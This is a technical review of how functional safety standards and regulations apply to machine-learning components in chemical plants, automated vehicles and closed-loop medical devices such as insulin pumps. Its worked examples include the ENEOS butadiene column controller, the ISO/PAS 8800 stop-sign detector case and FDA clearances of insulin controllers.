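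A deep network in a level controller is at level C. If it is also Class III, the scheme has no accepted way to assess it, even when a conventional trip protects the vessel. A plant could still argue directly from IEC 61511 by treating the network as an unreliable part of normal control and giving it no safety credit, but this works only if the safeguards can handle anything the network might do.

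A more basic difficulty is verifying a learned trip's failure rate, because engineers cannot calculate it from known component failure rates as they can for the switch, logic and valve of a conventional trip. By the 3/n rule, verifying a limit of one failure in 100 demands takes about 300 failure-free demands. The vessel produces one demand every five years, so nearly all of them would have to come from a simulator. Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024), in *AI and Functional safety*, expect AI inside a plant's safety functions only in rare cases. They list the extra work it would need, including data preparation, training, and monitoring of the model's inputs and outputs, and point out that existing functional safety standards do not cover these steps. Their proposed design includes a simpler backup that can take over.

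Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, objects to how TR 5469 describes an AI system, as a model that contains the knowledge and a conventional algorithm that uses it, for example to make a prediction. Under that description, the algorithm can be checked like any other software. Ladkin compares this with flight controllers that NASA tested, in which a neural network helped to set the commands to the aircraft's control surfaces and engines. The learned part is inside those controllers, and their output can cause harm directly, so any added safety function has to sit between the controller and the actuators. The objection is weaker for a soft sensor, which outputs a prediction, than for a learned controller that moves valves. It also doesn't weaken the case for a separate trip, which can stop the process whatever commands the controller sends.

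### The planned standard, Japan's guidelines and EU law

ISO/IEC TS 22440, a stricter successor to TR 5469, will have three parts, containing requirements, guidance and examples. According to *Artificial intelligence*, the entry for the first part from the German standards body DIN, the requirements cover the same three uses, and companies will apply them together with existing functional safety standards. BSI, the British standards body, notes that specialists in AI and in functional safety are writing the series jointly.

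A plant cannot yet treat compliance with ISO/IEC TS 22440 as settled evidence of safety. The comment period on the draft of *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* closed on 11 April 2026. When the consultancy Reynolds & Moore advertised a webinar for 30 June, it still described the specification as a draft that might change. In an abstract, the certification company exida acknowledges that the path has been longer than expected and raises the possibility that crucial methods are still missing.

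One open question is how strictly to regulate safeguards that reduce risk by less than a factor of 10 and so fall below SIL 1. Kindermann (2025), in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, reports that some people want only light rules. Kindermann, who heads functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, would still ask developers for managed requirements, version control and solid proof that the concept works. The stricter view seems right for a predictive alarm, because crediting the alarm with a risk reduction factor of only 5 would still cut the calculated accident rate to a fifth, and the plant might then choose a weaker trip.

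Japanese authorities, including the industry ministry METI, first published guidelines on the reliability of AI in plant safety in 2020. The guidelines start from the needs of the whole plant, as a safety target based on harm does, and work out what the AI component has to achieve. They then set requirements for the component's data, model and software. For the vessel, this last step would include checking that the training data cover foaming.

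The Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), one of the two most important European Union laws here, applies from 20 January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour", as well as machinery that contains them. It is open to argument whether this wording covers a model that engineers freeze before installation.

The EU's AI Act (2024/1689) places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, which, as Myklebust and colleagues note, include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Chemical plants are not listed, but a learned safety component can also count as high-risk if it belongs to a product, such as a machine, that needs an outside assessment under other EU law. The 2024 text's definition of a safety component includes parts whose failure endangers people, so a model may still fall under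 the Act even if it has no role in the trip.

The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for safety components in products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028. Companies should check the current consolidated text before planning around either pair of dates.

### The butadiene column at Yokkaichi

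ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, has used a learned controller since 2022 to operate two valves on a distillation column that purifies butadiene at its Yokkaichi plant. Operators used to adjust the valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, which saves steam. Conventional automatic control had not achieved this, partly because changes in the weather disturbed the column. The main accounts are Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, based on a talk by ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura, and Yokogawa's customer story *"A world's first" is now routine*. Yokogawa supplied the controller and sponsored the Control Global article.

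The controller uses reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries actions, receives a score for the results and learns which actions score best. Unlike a soft sensor, the controller outputs valve settings directly. The project began in August 2020 with a government subsidy. Two of its leading figures, one from each company, had served on the committee that drafted Japan's plant-safety guidelines.

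The companies introduced the controller in three stages. First, the team trained the algorithm on a simulator built from plant data, where its mistakes could do no damage. Engineers then compared the controller's actions with plant data and their own knowledge of the process. If they found its behavior hard to explain or the energy savings unclear, they returned it to training. For the next six months, the controller only made recommendations, which operators reviewed and, if they accepted them, entered into the control system themselves. This was a good way to find bad advice with little risk. But because operators rejected bad recommendations, this stage could not test how the controller would recover from its own mistakes.

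In the third stage, the controller moved the valves itself. It ran for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, without a manual takeover or any product outside specification. It sometimes used the valves in ways the operators had not thought of, and several operators phoned a manager to ask whether they could switch it off. After a maintenance shutdown, the trial continued for most of a year, with outside temperatures varying by about 40°C. Yokogawa (2023) announced on 30 March 2023 that ENEOS had formally adopted the system. By the time of Sakura's talk, it had been in use for more than four years without problems that the company attributed to the model. The companies report that it uses 40% less steam than manual control did.

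Fixed rules limit what the controller can do. The control system's alarms remain active, as do its interlocks, which block unsafe actions automatically, and the plant has separate safety instrumentation. Operators can stop the controller at any time and return to normal control. In Sakura's words, "the AI model was never the only safety barrier." Under TR 5469, this is a learned controller guarded by conventional safety, probably at usage level C. A plant applying IEC 61511 would assume that the controller fails dangerously at least 0.1 times a year and would design the other layers to handle those failures.

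The trial is good evidence that the controller can run this column well, but much weaker evidence about rare dangerous failures. If no such failure occurred in the 35 days, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 31 failures a year. Four years without one would lower the bound to 0.75 a year, still more than seven times the 0.1 a year that analysts assume for an ordinary control loop. When a plant employee calls the controller's reliability "100%", this can only mean that nothing has gone wrong so far.

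The companies' accounts give no figures for how often the fixed rules overrode the controller, alarms sounded or operators stopped the controller after the first trial. An assessor would need these figures to estimate how often the other layers have to act because of the controller. It is also unclear which sensors the fixed rules use. If they use the same level gauge as the controller, they add little protection when that gauge is wrong. The alarm layer may also have changed. Operators who no longer adjust the valves every 15 minutes have less work and stress, which may help them respond to alarms, but they also get less practice at running the column by hand.

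The 40% saving is relative to operators adjusting valves by hand, so the comparison does not show how much of it required a learned controller. A conventional controller tuned on the new simulator might have achieved some of the saving.

The accounts also differ on whether the controller stayed the same. Yokogawa's 2023 announcement says the same model remained in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown, and presents this as a sign of robustness. The customer story describes a new version, "with even higher stability," that started work in April 2022, after the shutdown following the first trial. Both can be true if they refer to different shutdowns. In that case, the 35-day record belongs to the earlier version. The plant was also already building another model when Yokogawa interviewed its staff. To judge the four-year record, an assessor would need to know which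 version ran when and what the engineers tested before each change.

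## Meeting the safety rules for vehicles

A plant can treat a learned controller as unreliable and rely on a separate trip to stop the process, but a car's backups are more limited. A simple radar brake can detect a pedestrian who is already in the road, but a car at 15 m/s needs 26 m to stop and may not stop in time. No instrument directly measures whether a person on the curb is about to step out, so the car has to predict this. Vehicle standards therefore have to cover prediction errors as well as faulty equipment.

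### Five standards and one pedestrian

Suppose a person stands at the curb looking at a phone. The car's predictor estimates they will stay there, so the car keeps its speed. The person steps out and the car hits them. Engineers later find that the camera was clean, the computer made no errors and the software matched its design.

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, including their software. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where that harm could occur, and how easily the people involved could avoid it. The rating gives an automotive safety integrity level from A to D. Higher levels require stricter development and lower hardware failure rates, and at level D the usual target for dangerous random hardware failures is below 10⁻⁸ per hour. A collision in which no hardware failed does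 not count against this target.

ISO 26262 also covers design faults, and poor training can reasonably be called one if a programmer swapped two labels in the training data. But a predictor can meet its whole specification, such as 98% accuracy, and still be wrong about a particular person, in which case there is no malfunction to find.

ISO 21448 covers accidents of this kind and calls the weakness a functional insufficiency and the circumstance that exposes it a triggering condition. If the predictor relies too much on whether people look at the traffic, that reliance is the insufficiency, and the phone is the triggering condition. Engineers look for such combinations, estimate the risk, and improve the system or restrict its use, for example by making the vehicle slow down near anyone at the curb. They also have to search for triggering conditions that nobody has thought of, which is harder.

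ISO/PAS 8800:2024 applies both approaches to AI. According to ISO, it covers insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements in production road vehicles, focusing on machine learning. It is a publicly available specification, which needs less international agreement than a full standard. ISO already lists it as due for revision.

The other two documents cover the whole automated vehicle. ISO/TS 5083 gives guidance on designing and testing one. UL 4600, from the American standards organization UL, requires a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The standard lists many hazards and weak arguments for developers to consider, but it sets no acceptable accident rate.

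| Standard | Covers | Example of a problem it should reveal |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions | A memory fault corrupts the prediction |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards without a malfunction | The predictor fails when people look at phones |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI elements | The training data contain too few such people |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Design and testing of the whole vehicle | The car drives too fast to stop if the prediction is wrong |
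| UL 4600 | Safety case for the whole vehicle | The maker assumes, without evidence, that people look before crossing |

A vehicle maker needs several of these standards at once. For instance, the 0.25 s limit on late predictions comes from analyzing the whole vehicle. ISO/PAS 8800 then guides building and testing a predictor that meets this limit, and ISO 26262 covers the computer that runs the predictor.

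### ISO/PAS 8800 applied to a stop sign

BSI's worked example, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), applies the ISO/PAS 8800 procedure to a learned detector that finds road signs in camera images, draws a box around each one and labels it. The steps are the same for the pedestrian predictor, although it estimates what will happen next rather than what is there now.

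The developer first derives safety requirements for the AI. The developer also defines the inputs the system must handle, both as road conditions and as image formats. Each requirement must trace to either a requirement on the vehicle or a known cause of errors. If the AI meets a requirement only in some conditions, the developer must report this to the team responsible for the whole vehicle.

Hawkins starts from the number of stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, and turns this into the permitted probability of missing a single sign. The frame rate, the braking distance and the way the car combines successive images then lead to three requirements:

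- The detector must find a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the images taken within 80 m of it.
- It must not report a stop sign that isn't there. The limit is ambiguously worded but seems to allow false reports in 1% of images.
- It must place the sign within 1.2 m of its true position.

Hawkins gives neither the permitted number of misses per 1,000 miles nor the calculation that leads to 95%, so a reader cannot check whether the figure is strict enough. The figure applies to single images, as does SMIRK's 7% limit on missed pedestrians. At 15 m/s and ten images a second, the car takes about 53 images over the last 80 m before a sign. A detector can score about 95% by missing each sign in two or three of those images, which does little harm. It can also score 95% by detecting 19 of every 20 signs in all their images and the other sign in none, perhaps because that sign is faded, and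 the car then drives past one stop sign in 20. The requirement needs a second limit, on signs missed altogether.

The limit on false reports also depends on the rest of the car. At ten images a second, a 1% false-report rate means the system reports a stop sign that isn't there about every ten seconds, so the car must not brake based on a single image.

For the architecture, the developer has to justify the choice of AI technology and add measures that reduce the harm from its remaining errors. In the example, one such measure is a filter that rejects images that are too dark or noisy and can put the vehicle into a safe state. The developer also has to check how the computer used for training differs from the one in the car.

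At this stage Hawkins replaces the three requirements with one score, mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90. It combines the share of real signs found, the share of reported signs that are real, and how well the boxes overlap the true ones. A single score makes models easier to compare, but it can hide a dangerous change, since two detectors can both score 0.90 while one misses more signs and the other reports more signs that aren't there. Hawkins therefore requires the developer to show that 0.90 satisfies all three original requirements. It would be safer to keep the three as separate tests as well.

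The detector must also reach 0.90 across four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three levels each of ambient light, sign obstruction and sign damage.

**Data.** ISO/PAS 8800 requires the developer to look for weaknesses in the data that could lead to a breach of a safety requirement, and to prevent or reduce them. In the example, the images have to suit the car's camera and British roads, be labelled accurately, include enough examples of each sign and cover every realistic combination of conditions.

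The last of these is very demanding. The listed levels give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, although some may not be realistic. The dataset has about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign. Even if the images were spread evenly, each combination would have only about 30, fewer than one for each type of sign. The example has too few images of heavy rain and makes up the shortfall with synthetic ones, some of them made with generative AI. Training on these images can improve the detector's performance in rain, but testing on them measures its performance in synthetic rain, which may differ from real rain.

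The images also come from Germany. The developer removes signs that Britain does not use, which deals with irrelevant examples but does not supply scenes of traffic driving on the left. An assessor should ask for results on British roads, because the developer knows about this distribution shift before the car is sold.

**Verification.** The developer trains many candidate models, starting from a network built for an autonomous truck, and picks the one with the best balance between missed signs and false detections. The best result among many candidates is partly due to luck, so the final test needs new data. In the example, people who took no part in development assemble these data and add conditions that are hard for human drivers, such as fog combined with low light and a partly hidden sign. ISO/PAS 8800 requires a pass/fail criterion for every test of an AI component but lets the developer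 choose it.

The chosen model keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. Hawkins says the aim is to show that the detector is no worse in fog than a competent human driver. The test does not show this, because it includes no human score and does not relate the haze level to visibility on a road, but it would support a narrower claim about simulated haze. If the detector fails in thick fog, the developer can agree with the vehicle team on a narrower operating range.

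ISO/PAS 8800 requires tests of the AI component, tests after each stage of integration, and a final check that the AI meets its safety requirements inside the vehicle. The example stops before that final check, which would show how the car responds when detections appear and disappear. Driving experiments can supply this evidence.

**Assurance argument and operation.** Each step adds claims and evidence to an argument that the AI is acceptably safe, which Hawkins's example builds in five parts. The contents list published by ISO also includes sections on work after release, such as collecting field data, periodically re-evaluating the argument, and retraining and re-approving the model. Hawkins's example does not cover this later work.

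### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires on uncertainty

Hawkins restates the specification's main requirements for design, data, verification and validation, and deriving safety requirements. None of them sets a numerical limit or requires a predictor to produce a prediction interval or a calibrated probability. The figures 95%, 80 m, 1.2 m and 0.90 come from the example.

ISO lists sections of ISO/PAS 8800 on deriving refined safety requirements "to manage uncertainty", on metrics and thresholds, and on the role of quantitative targets. A developer might manage uncertainty by lowering the car's speed or narrowing its operating range, even if the model reports no uncertainty. A company that claims to conform should therefore say which requirement its uncertainty estimate supports, because a general reference to the specification does not show that the estimate is good.

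The procedure gives a good reason to test an uncertainty estimate when the car's actions depend on it. Suppose the car keeps its speed only when the predictor puts the chance that a person will step into its path below 1 in 1,000. An error in that estimate can cause a collision, so the developer should require that no more than 1 in 1,000 of the people given such a low estimate step out. By the 3/n rule, supporting this with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 such encounters in which nobody steps out.

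Hawkins's stop-sign example does not require the detector's confidence to be accurate. The detector could be badly overconfident about the signs it reports and still reach the required score, which matters if another part of the car uses that confidence to decide whether to brake.

### The UN rules of June 2026

ISO and UL standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted two sets of requirements for automated driving systems, which perform the whole driving task while they are active. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries whose authorities approve vehicles before sale and recognize each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 has matching technical requirements and also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

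*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Sidley, describes the January draft, to which negotiators made mostly minor changes before the vote. The maker must run a safety management system, a set of company procedures for finding and controlling risks from development through to use on the road, with internal and independent external audits. The maker must also submit a safety case showing that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk.

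Evidence can come from simulation, test tracks and public roads. The maker has to show that its simulation is credible and explain where it stops being reliable. Authorities can then ask for demonstrations or more tests. For the pedestrian predictor, a credible simulator would need simulated pedestrians that respond to the approaching car roughly as real people do, and the maker would have to show this with observations from the road.

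After sale, the maker must monitor the vehicles, investigate safety problems and report them to the authorities. An on-board recorder stores the data needed to reconstruct events. Robotaxi recalls have shown that some faults are discovered only in service. The US carmakers' association, Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), warned that the draft's injury threshold for reporting, "medical attention", could include someone who buys a bandage at a pharmacy. A low threshold produces trivial reports, but it also gives authorities more events from which to spot a pattern before someone dies.

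The rules leave several decisions to the maker:

- It defines the operating range, including roads, speeds, weather and lighting.
- It chooses the technology, so it doesn't have to use a separate pedestrian predictor or an uncertainty estimate.
- It decides how to show that the car is at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". A British proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) would have makers explain their method, which could compare the car with a model driver or assess its behavior directly.
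- It selects the test scenarios and justifies their number. Draft guidance summarized by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) tells assessors to judge coverage by road environment, driving skills, types of scenario and traffic rules together, because none is enough alone.

A maker could therefore set the limit for late pedestrian predictions at one in 1,000 encounters or one in 10,000, and neither figure would automatically pass or fail.

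### When and where the rules apply

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties to the underlying 1958 agreement six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that the rules would enter into force in about a month, which conflicts with this timetable. The EU, Japan and the UK are parties to the agreement, but a country can still decline to apply the regulation.

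The global technical regulation comes under a separate agreement from 1998. According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), Australia, Canada, China, the EU, Japan, the UK, the US and five other countries voted for it, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. The regulation does not bind carmakers until a country puts it into national law. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, explains that each party is expected to start that process but can give written notice that it is unable to adopt the rules.

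Sidley thinks the US almost certainly won't copy the UN text into its own regulations, partly because US vehicle standards must be specific and objective. The agency is instead updating its voluntary guidance, and the comment period runs until 31 July 2027. Beijing Daily's *中国牵头制定 全球首个自动驾驶全球技术法规获批* (2026) reported in June that a mandatory Chinese standard was complete and awaiting approval. It covers the core of the UN text and adds more detailed technical requirements and standard test scenarios.

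### Should the rules have pass marks?

The UN requirements mostly specify outcomes, such as not causing a collision, and let manufacturers decide how to achieve them. The drafts rely less on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria" than on safety management, the safety case and monitoring, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, head of safe autonomy at Warwick Manufacturing Group, welcomes the technology-neutral approach and expects common rules to prevent a patchwork of national ones.

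Statistics also support this approach. If a car passes 100 staged pedestrian crossings without a failure, the 3/n rule shows only that its failure rate in crossings like these is below about 3%. That bound is 300 times the limit of 1 in 10,000 used earlier. A maker that knows the scenarios in advance can also tune the car to pass them. A short test can't replace the simulation, millions of miles of driving and analysis of braking distance that a safety case can draw on.

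The main objection to the global regulation is that it doesn't make clear how much evidence is enough. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supported adopting it but complained that the human-driver comparison "lacks objective measurement criteria" and that the draft gives no benchmark for sufficient validation. Carmakers have an interest in a clear threshold, and the Alliance also called some of the simulation requirements too prescriptive. But it is right about the measurement problem, because two makers could choose different model drivers, and the one with the slower model driver would find the comparison easier to pass.

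The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer transport, welcomed the requirement for anticipatory behavior in draft EU rules for automated vehicles, but objected that the assessment did not explicitly cover it. A rule can therefore require a car to anticipate a pedestrian stepping into the road even if no one tests how well it does so. No. 185 has similar gaps. According to GlobalAutoRegs, in September 2026 the UK listed requirements in it that have no specific assessment provision, and asked whether to align, simplify or remove the assessment section.

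Fixed tests would work best as a minimum requirement alongside the safety case, roughly as China plans. A car that hits a dummy in an ordinary daytime crossing test should fail regardless of its safety case. For rarer dangers, the authority should require the maker to set its own pass mark before testing, based on the potential harm.

This becomes harder when one AI model does everything from reading camera images to choosing how to drive. Japan has asked the UN group to consider specific requirements for such end-to-end systems, because investigators may be unable to reproduce a decision or find the cause of an accident. An end-to-end model may also have no separate pedestrian prediction for testers to compare with the 0.25 s limit. The maker would then have to set the limit on the car's braking instead, and test it in enough encounters to include the rare ones where the car brakes too late.

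## Meeting the safety rules for medical devices that act on predictions

A car can slow down or stop when its prediction is unreliable, but an insulin pump that stops for long endangers the patient. Medical rules therefore focus on what a device does when normal control fails and who takes over. The rules also differ between devices that act on the patient automatically and those that warn a clinician, even if both use the same prediction.

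### Acting on the patient or warning a clinician

The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers devices that act automatically, including insulin pumps, anesthesia machines, ventilators and systems that adjust blood-pressure drugs. It does not cover monitors that only warn, such as those showing the Hypotension Prediction Index, a score for the risk of low blood pressure.

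| | Acts by itself | Warns a clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Insulin pump | Blood-pressure monitor |
| Effect of a wrong prediction | Wrong dose before anyone checks | Needless treatment or false reassurance |
| Main test | The whole loop, including the patient | Clinicians with the device against clinicians without it |

A warning helps only if someone responds correctly. Suppose a monitor predicts 95 of 100 episodes of low blood pressure and clinicians respond in time to 80% of those warnings, or 76 episodes. If they would have responded in time to 70 without the monitor, the benefit is 6 episodes in 100, and needless treatment after false alarms could outweigh it. The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) therefore recommends considering how well the user and device perform together. For software that helps doctors read medical images,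 the main evidence is usually a comparison of doctors working with and without it.

The same forecast can move from one route to the other. *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes an FDA discussion paper that ranks risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could cause. The discussion paper covers only generative AI, but its scheme also fits a glucose forecast. Connecting the forecast to a pump makes the device more independent, even if the model stays the same.

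### ISO 14971 and IEC 60601-1-10

ISO 14971 is the general standard for managing the risks of medical devices, where risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The maker identifies hazards, estimates the risk from each one, decides whether it is acceptable, reduces it if necessary and checks that the reduction works. The maker, rather than the standard, sets the acceptable level of risk. The maker also keeps the analysis up to date with information from production and use.

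An insulin pump that forecasts glucose every five minutes makes about 105,000 forecasts a year. If 1 in 10,000 is dangerously high, each user gets about ten such forecasts a year. If 1 in 1,000 of those leads to severe low glucose, 100,000 users will have about 1,000 severe events a year. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how many events those users would have had with their previous treatment. Errors also tend to occur in successive forecasts, so the maker should count runs of errors as well as single errors.

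When a risk is too high, ISO 14971 puts safer design first, then protective measures, and warnings last. A limit on the dose is therefore better than a warning in the manual. The 2025 draft cautions that telling users about a significant risk may not be enough to control it. The FDA also recommends AAMI CR34971, a guide to applying ISO 14971 to machine learning.

IEC 60601-1-10 covers the development of controllers that automatically regulate a body variable, such as blood glucose. It treats the patient as part of the control loop and has the manufacturer specify how the variable should respond. If a user lowers the glucose target from 150 to 110 mg/dL, the specification would cover how long glucose takes to settle, how far from the target it settles and how far it dips below the target. A dip to 98 mg/dL is an overshoot of 12 mg/dL, or 30% of the 40 mg/dL change. Because these measures describe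 the effect on the patient, they can reveal harmful prediction errors that are not apparent from average forecast accuracy.

The standard also covers alarms, data logging, fallback modes and disturbances such as meals. The FDA recommends following it or an equivalent method.

### Hazards from the patient, the device and the user

Patients respond differently to the same dose, and one patient's response changes with illness, time of day, meals and other drugs. Under the 2023 guidance, makers should establish how much the response varies in normal and worst-case conditions, and how the device differs from current care. For instance, the device may rely on a single measurement where a clinician could examine the whole patient.

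Hazards from the device include sensor noise, lost communication, delays and an actuator that delivers a different dose from the one the algorithm commanded. Hazards from use often come from the automation, because people who no longer adjust a treatment themselves may check it less often, trust the device too readily, lose track of the patient's condition and forget how to take over.

Automatic control can also hide a patient's decline. If a device keeps increasing the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure, a bleeding patient's reading may stay normal, so the low-pressure alarm never sounds. The FDA recommends showing current and past doses, with alarms where necessary, so that staff can notice the rising dose.

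### Algorithm, sensor and actuator

Makers can base the control algorithm on a mathematical model of the body, clinical rules or machine learning. Even simple rules need care. Suppose clinicians in a study adjusted an infusion once an hour using a fixed table, and a device applies the same table every few minutes. The device may increase the dose again before the first increase has taken effect, so the maker has to examine how the faster updates affect the patient.

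A sensor that is accurate enough for a display may not be accurate enough to control a dose, because it often measures a substitute for the quantity that matters. In the FDA's example, a device is meant to control the oxygen level in a newborn's arterial blood but has to rely on a pulse oximeter, which estimates that level through the skin. A glucose sensor similarly measures fluid under the skin, where glucose lags behind the blood. If glucose falls steadily by 2 mg/dL a minute and the reading lags by 10 minutes, the reading is 20 mg/dL too high. That error would use up almost half of the 42.5 mg/dL margin calculated earlier for Control-IQ+, even if the sensor's next readings were forecast perfectly.

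The actuator has to be accurate over periods no longer than the time between the algorithm's decisions. A pump can deliver the right amount over an hour and still be far off in any given five minutes.

### Fallback modes and dose limits

In this guidance, a fallback mode is the state a device enters after it detects a fault. If a sensor disconnects, for example, the device might continue the drug at a preset rate and alert the user. The FDA also wants the device to display why it switched, how much drug it has delivered and the patient's recent vital signs. The design must allow for the time a person needs to react. Before automatic control resumes, the user should enter any treatment given in the meantime, so that the device can stay within its safety limits.

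A fallback mode protects the patient only if the device detects the problem. A predictor can be badly wrong about an unfamiliar patient without triggering a fault signal, and dose limits matter more in those cases. The guidance suggests limiting the dose rate, changes in that rate, and the total dose over time, including any drug the body has not yet responded to.

An insulin dose calculation needs to account for earlier doses that are still working. Suppose one unit lowers a patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL, glucose is now 120 mg/dL, and half a unit from an earlier dose has yet to act. A calculation that ignores that half unit would predict that another unit lowers glucose to 70 mg/dL, but glucose would actually fall to 45 mg/dL if nothing else changed.

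### Simulation, hardware and animal tests

Trials cannot cover every combination of patient, disturbance and fault, so the FDA accepts simulation as a supplement to animal and clinical studies, and sometimes as an alternative. Simulating both the patient and the device lets the maker test many patients and failures. Hardware-in-the-loop tests connect the real device to a simulated patient and can reveal delays and hardware limits. Animal studies should address what analysis, bench tests and clinical studies cannot, and the maker has to explain how the animal's response differs from a person's.

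The FDA expects that the patient model used to evaluate a device will generally differ from the one used to design it, and recommends checking the model against independent data. This is particularly useful for a learned predictor, which may pick up quirks of the simulator that produced its training data and would then score better when tested in that same simulator.

### What the 2023 guidance leaves open

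The guidance expressly gives no specific recommendations on machine learning and refers manufacturers to the agency's Q-Submission program, where they can ask for feedback before applying. It does call for a description of the model, the training process, the split between training and test data, and how well those data represent the intended patients, but it sets no limit on prediction error.

Consulting the FDA suits this field because an anesthesia machine and an insulin pump need different evidence. But the FDA advises one company at a time, so a hospital or another maker cannot easily use its advice as a benchmark. An assessor should ask for the FDA's feedback and compare it with the tests the maker ran.

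### What the 2025 draft adds

The January 2025 draft covers AI in medical devices generally and refers readers to the 2023 guidance for further advice on closed-loop technology.

The FDA wants information on the uncertainty of a device's outputs because it helps reviewers interpret them. The draft asks makers to explain any calibration of the model's output and to give confidence intervals for performance estimates. These intervals show how precisely a study measured average performance, not how wrong the next forecast may be. The draft doesn't require prediction intervals, which would show this, or set a target for their coverage. A maker could therefore report average glucose error very precisely and still give the controller no usable estimate of uncertainty.

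The draft also warns about software that rejects low-quality inputs, because some rejected cases may be difficult rather than low-quality. If the software rejects 100 of 1,000 cases and the predictor is right in 855 of the other 900, the reported accuracy is 95%. The draft suggests a worst-case check that counts every rejected case as a failure, which lowers the accuracy to 85.5%.

Makers should generally report results for subgroups defined by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease, clinical site and equipment. Good average performance can hide poor performance in one subgroup, just as good average coverage can hide frequent misses during plant upsets. But the study does not need enough patients for a statistically reliable result in a subgroup unless the maker makes a specific claim about it. By the 3/n rule, finding no severe events in a subgroup of 60 patients is still compatible with a true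 rate of 5%.

A device's performance can change after release as patients, equipment or users' behavior change. The FDA says makers should generally have a plan for detecting and correcting this, but whether they must submit the plan depends on the device's route to market. The FDA generally doesn't require the plan under the 510(k) route, where a maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A plan may be necessary for a new type of device on the De Novo route, and it may be a condition of premarket approval, the route for the highest-risk devices.

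This is a weakness for insulin controllers, which now commonly use the 510(k) route. According to the draft, users may be less likely to notice a change in performance when a process is highly automated. The regulation specific to these controllers partly addresses this weakness by letting the FDA require data collection after sale.

The FDA has been slow to finalize the draft. The agency put it on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported on 2 October that finalizing it was among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027, but no final version had appeared by early December 2026. In *Industry groups call for changes to FDA's guidance*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, two associations of device makers object that the draft concentrates on complex AI devices and neglects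 simpler ones. Reducing paperwork for simple models would be reasonable if the reduction also depended on the possible harm, because even a simple predictor can cause an insulin overdose.

### Two insulin controllers

Unlike the guidance, the regulation for insulin controllers (21 CFR 862.1356) is binding. It requires clinical data from the intended patients, a study showing that users can operate the device safely, and evidence that treatment stays safe when communication fails. The controller must also log its commands, malfunctions and alarms. It may take glucose readings only from sensors cleared for this kind of use, unless the FDA accepts an alternative.

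Two recent clearances show how makers meet these rules. The FDA (2025) cleared an update to Insulet's Omnipod 5 algorithm in December 2025. It cleared Medtronic's SmartGuard in February 2026, according to the FDA record republished by Innolitics.

| | SmartGuard | Omnipod 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic dosing | Adaptive control, adjusted every 5 minutes | Small doses based on current and predicted glucose |
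| Glucose target | 100, 110 or 120 mg/dL; temporarily 150 | 100 to 150 mg/dL |
| Sensor input | Compatible continuous glucose monitor | Compatible continuous glucose monitor |
| Manual mode | User sets the insulin; optional automatic suspension | User sets background insulin |
| Maximum automatic dose | Not stated | Not stated, but the pump has a maximum-delivery alert |
| Machine learning | Not mentioned | "N/A" in the database entry |

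In manual mode, Medtronic's separate Predictive Low Glucose feature can suspend insulin when the 30-minute forecast reaches a limit between 50 and 90 mg/dL. The suspension lasts from 30 minutes to 2 hours, though the user can end it at any time. The 2-hour limit is sensible because a forecast that stays too low would otherwise leave the patient without insulin.

Neither summary specifies exactly when automatic control ends. Insulet changed one alert so that users can remain in Automated Mode after acknowledging it. This avoids sending people back to manual dosing unnecessarily, but makes it easier to dismiss a warning without finding the cause. The summary lists no separate user study of the new alert. An assessor should ask whether users check the sensor and insulin delivery before they acknowledge it.

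The Omnipod update also lowered the minimum target from 110 to 100 mg/dL. If glucose simply varied around the target with a standard deviation of 15, the share of readings below 70 would rise from 0.4% to 2.3%. A real controller responds to falling glucose, so Insulet tested the change on simulated patients. According to the FDA, simulated results at 100 were at most an agreed margin worse than real-world results at 110. This comparison is risky because a simulator that gives overly favorable results could hide the harm from a lower target. An assessor should also ask for simulated results at 110, to see whether they match the real ones.

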